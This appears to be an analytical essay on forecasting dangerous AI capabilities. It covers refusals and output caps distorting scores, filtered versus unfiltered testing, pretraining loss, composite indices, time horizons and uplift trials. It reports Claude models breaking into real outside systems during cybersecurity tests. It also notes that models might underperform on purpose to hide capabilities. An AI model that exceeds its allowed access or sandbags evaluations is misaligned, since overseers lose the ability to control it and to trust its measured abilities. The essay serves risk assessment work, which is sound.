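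The audit also contains a reversal between siblings. Google's lighter Gemini-3-Flash had the highest rate of all, 50.7%, compared with 28.5% for Gemini-3-Pro. Pro refused 27.1% of the prompts and Flash only 6.7%, which explains part of the gap. But to match Flash, Pro would have had to succeed on more than four fifths of the prompts it refused, and it succeeded on only 39% of the others. Flash was therefore probably better at this task. A developer that tests only its flagship model and assumes the smaller siblings are less dangerous could miss a case like this. Treating Flash's score as an upper bound for Pro on other biological tasks would be just as risky, since larger siblings lead in most comparisons.

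Some of the low rates may be artifacts. Quan and colleagues capped the open models at 2,048 tokens. QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, gave a usable sequence for only 7.1% of prompts, but software predicted the folded shapes of those sequences with the highest average confidence in the audit. The cap may have cut off most of the model's answers. Rerunning it with a higher cap would show whether its 1.4% rate reflects low ability.

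The rate is also only a computational estimate. Quan and colleagues didn't make any of the proteins in a laboratory, and passing the checks doesn't show that anyone could make a protein or that it would work. The audit is better evidence of why models score low than of how dangerous the high-scoring models are.

### With or without the safeguards

For some decisions, a forecast of harm should use the model's score with its filter on, because the public never gets the unfiltered model. If the filter blocks every request for help with a weapon, that score is zero. For other decisions, the filtered score measures the wrong thing.

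| Decision | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a model to the public behind filters | The product, while skilled testers try to get around the filters |
| How strongly to guard the weights against theft | The model without safeguards |
| Whether to publish the weights | The model without safeguards, after further training on the dangerous task |
| What staff may do with a model inside the company | The version that staff use |
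| When future models will reach a threshold | The model without safeguards, tested the same way at every size |

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters. Filters can also fail while the developer believes they work. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its estimate of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. During such a gap, a forecast that assumes working filters doesn't describe the product in use.

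Companies may run their models internally without the filters. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that, according to the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, labs have often not deployed safeguards internally. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards of the released versions, as is standard for such tests, so scores for the filtered products would not have predicted what these models could do.

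Even for the public product, it is better to forecast ability and safeguards separately. If g is the share of harmful requests that get past the safeguards and a is the model's success rate on those, the product succeeds on g × a of all harmful requests. Suppose a rises from 20% to 60% between two models, while a better filter cuts g from 10% to 3%. The product's success rate falls from 2% to 1.8%. A curve fitted to those two figures slopes downward, even though someone who stole the newer model and ran it without the filter would have a model that succeeds three times as often.

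The two parts also change at different speeds. A developer can replace a filter in a day, as Anthropic did when it re-released Fable 5, and a trend fitted to earlier scores cannot predict the change.

### What an underestimate would cost

Underestimating a model's capabilities is most dangerous when little else would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from *misaligned* models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, was low as of July 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less confidence in the safeguards and the alignment training.

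A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much an error in capability tests can matter. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is capable of causing it, the model tries to, and the safeguards fail. If the chances are 2%, 30% and 30%, and the three are independent, the total risk is 0.18%. If the tests were wrong and the model is certainly capable, the risk is 9%. If the other two chances were only 1% each, the same mistake would leave the risk at 0.01%.

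Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic's tests had understated what the models could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, which could happen if they underperform on purpose, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

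METR had extensive non-public data for a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR doesn't attribute this to a scoring artifact. But when experts with good access can't tell which side of a threshold a model is on, a few points lost to refusals or truncation could determine whether it is judged to have crossed.

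### Pretraining loss as a cross-check

Refusals, output caps and answer extraction don't affect pretraining loss because the model doesn't have to answer anything. The software only reads the probabilities the base model assigns to a fixed text.

Pachocki published this measure for 13 OpenAI models, using the company's code that the models had not seen in training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast.

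For siblings that share training data and a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), comparing losses is a good way to spot suspect scores. If the larger model has a clearly lower loss but scores lower on a dangerous task, the evaluator should check the test before using the score in a forecast.

Loss is much less useful for predicting the dangerous ability itself. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later and, as Kaplan notes, teaches models to write code and solve science problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A forecaster who tracked only loss would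 have seen little progress in those years, even though the models learned to reason.

Loss can also have measurement problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 11% even if the model predicts the text equally well. Such a change could have hidden some progress between those two models. The tokenizer change came too early to explain the sharp break in 2026, but OpenAI also acknowledges that its set of test code is small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

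The largest gap is in the last step of the forecast, from loss to dangerous capability. Even with a perfect prediction of next year's loss, forecasters would not know whether a model with that loss could help make a weapon. They have to estimate that link from tests of dangerous tasks, which are subject to all the same artifacts as other evaluations.

### Composite indices and time horizons

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number, so a fault in one benchmark affects the result less. For example, counting Fable 5's refusals as failures sharply lowered its GPQA Diamond score but barely changed its average on Vals AI's main index.

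Averaging many tests into one index makes the index poor at detecting a specific danger. If an index gives ten tests equal weight and refusals lower a model's score on the only biology test by 20 points, the index drops by two points. It would also rise by only two points if a real gain in ability raised the biology score by 20. Indices are suited to forecasting general ability, which is relevant to dangers such as automated AI research, but they can't replace tests in biology or cybersecurity.

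Loss and capability indices can also disagree. In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke its trend, while Epoch AI's and METR's capability indices did not. METR's researchers have suggested that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone tests this hypothesis, a forecaster has to choose between a trend that has sped up and one that hasn't. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

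METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. To estimate the human times, METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took the failures into account, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But the horizon's doubling time, which forecasters use to project future horizons, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

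An error that affects all models about equally raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. The filter in the invented example distorted the forecast far more because it affected only the largest model. But a uniform error still shifts the forecast date. If horizons double every six months and every true horizon is 40% longer than the measured one, the forecast date is about three months too late.

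### Human-comparison trials

The most direct evidence comes from *uplift trials*, in which some people attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without. These trials measure how much the model adds to what people can already do, which is what a weapons threshold is about.

Trials still have some of the earlier problems. If participants use the filtered product, the trial measures that product rather than the underlying model. The published results can also be hard to interpret. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic compared people using the model with people using only the internet, who scored 25%, and set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. Ho and Berg point out that the threshold would be 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%.

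According to Ho and Berg, a trial may overstate the danger if the practice task is too easy or the laboratory already has equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It may understate the danger if it lasts weeks when a real attempt would take much longer, or if the volunteers are less determined than an attacker. Trials on paper don't test hands-on laboratory skills. Trials in a real laboratory are too expensive to repeat for every model, so Ho and Berg suggest running them at regular intervals, such as every six months.

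Each trial therefore gives forecasters one well-grounded point on the curve, and they have to use benchmarks to estimate the points between trials. They can check whether the models with higher benchmark scores also helped people more. If not, the benchmark is a bad basis for the curve, even if every answer was complete and correctly scored.

### Rules for missing evidence

Evaluators' advice on risk decisions addresses several of these errors. The standard practice in cybersecurity is to test without the released model's safeguards, as Anthropic did, so that refusals don't lower the score. On elicitation, METR warns against reading a benchmark score as a direct measure of usefulness, since agents may need more elicitation or human feedback before their work is usable. Early-warning thresholds leave a safety margin because they are set below the level at which the danger becomes serious.

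A margin should be at least as large as the likely measurement error. In the invented example, refusals alone leave 30 points of uncertainty, so a warning level set 10 points below the threshold would not protect the developer. The developer would have to test the model without its filter first. If that is impossible, it should refit the line, counting the largest model's missing answers as correct and the smallest model's as wrong, to get the earliest plausible date.

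In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey on the model's usefulness in research counted one missing response as a negative one. The survey was small, so a single response mattered. METR also asked for a larger sample, finer response options and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and the absence of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report. The mistake was the same as scoring a refusal as a wrong answer, but it affected an assessment of current risk. Neither this case nor the reanalysis of time horizons involved a dangerous-capability forecast that was corrected because someone had misread a larger model's score.
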